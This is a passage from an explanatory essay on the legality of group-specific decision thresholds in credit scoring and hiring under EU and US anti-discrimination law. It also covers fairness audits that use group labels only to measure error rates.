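The article does not require the organisations it newly covers to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to, but for credit and hiring only from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

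Permission to process data does not include permission to favour a group. EU equality directives let member states adopt positive action to prevent or compensate for disadvantages, so a private bank would generally need a basis in national law. The Court of Justice has also limited positive action in employment cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted priority for women when the employer also assessed each candidate individually and could decide in a man's favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. A fixed group threshold applies automatically, without individual assessment, so it resembles the schemes the court rejected.

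### Different treatment or permitted remedy?

With group thresholds, the bank refuses some applicants from A whom it would have approved if they had belonged to B. Critics consider this disparate treatment, whatever the bank's motive, and American case law strongly supports them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion test because white firefighters had done better on it. The city had wanted to avoid a disparate-impact claim, but the court required strong evidence that it would have lost one. People who think equal risks deserve equal treatment would also object on moral grounds.

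Defenders reply that applicants with the same score may not be equally likely to repay. In the running example, among people who score between 0.4 and 0.5, 40% of those in A repay and 50% of those in B. They argue that a shared threshold treats people with different chances of repaying as if they were the same, and that a correction by group fixes a faulty measurement. They add that organisations are expected to look for less harmful alternatives under disparate-impact law, and that legislators have sometimes allowed group-conscious remedies, such as positive action and special credit programmes.

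The argument from measurement is good, but it justifies little more than recalibration. Once a score of 0.45 means the same chance of repayment in both groups, the bank needs another reason to move B's threshold further. Accuracy may not be enough to make even a recalibration legal. The American ban on adjusting test scores has no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy, and in *Test-Achats* (2011) the EU's Court of Justice struck down an open-ended exemption that had let insurers use sex to set premiums, even though the exemption required statistical support.

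In American hiring, the text of the law leaves almost no doubt that group thresholds are unlawful. In American lending, the argument that they are a remedy was always uncertain and lost much of its support in 2026. In Europe, that argument could succeed only where national law provides for positive action and a person can override the result.

Methods that guess group membership may not avoid legal restrictions on using it. Delaney and colleagues describe their toolkit as "a form of positive discrimination", because it changes scores in response to perceived characteristics, and warn that it may be legally or ethically inappropriate in many situations. They also cite research suggesting that other fairness methods may do something similar in a hidden way. A model trained under a fairness constraint could learn to recognise an applicant's group and favour it without any explicit threshold.

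### Auditing and choosing among models

Auditing is much easier, because no applicant's decision depends on their group. The bank uses group labels only to measure error rates, and it needs them only for a sample. Where the law allows, it could ask past borrowers to volunteer their group, and keep the answers away from the staff and software that decide on loans. The sample must still include enough repayers and defaulters from each group.

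A bank can then use the audit to choose among models or settings that treat everyone alike. In the running example, lowering the shared threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the gap in true positive rates from 20 to 10 points and raises the total error only from 25% to 26.25%. The bank never needs to know who belongs to B. Group thresholds would have closed the whole gap with no increase in error, but the shared threshold is legally safer.

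In *Ricci*, the court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The city's mistake was to discard the results after candidates had sat the test and knew what they stood to lose. A bank or employer is therefore in a stronger legal position if it compares models before using any of them on real applicants, although someone could still challenge a choice made mainly to change the racial make-up of successful applicants.
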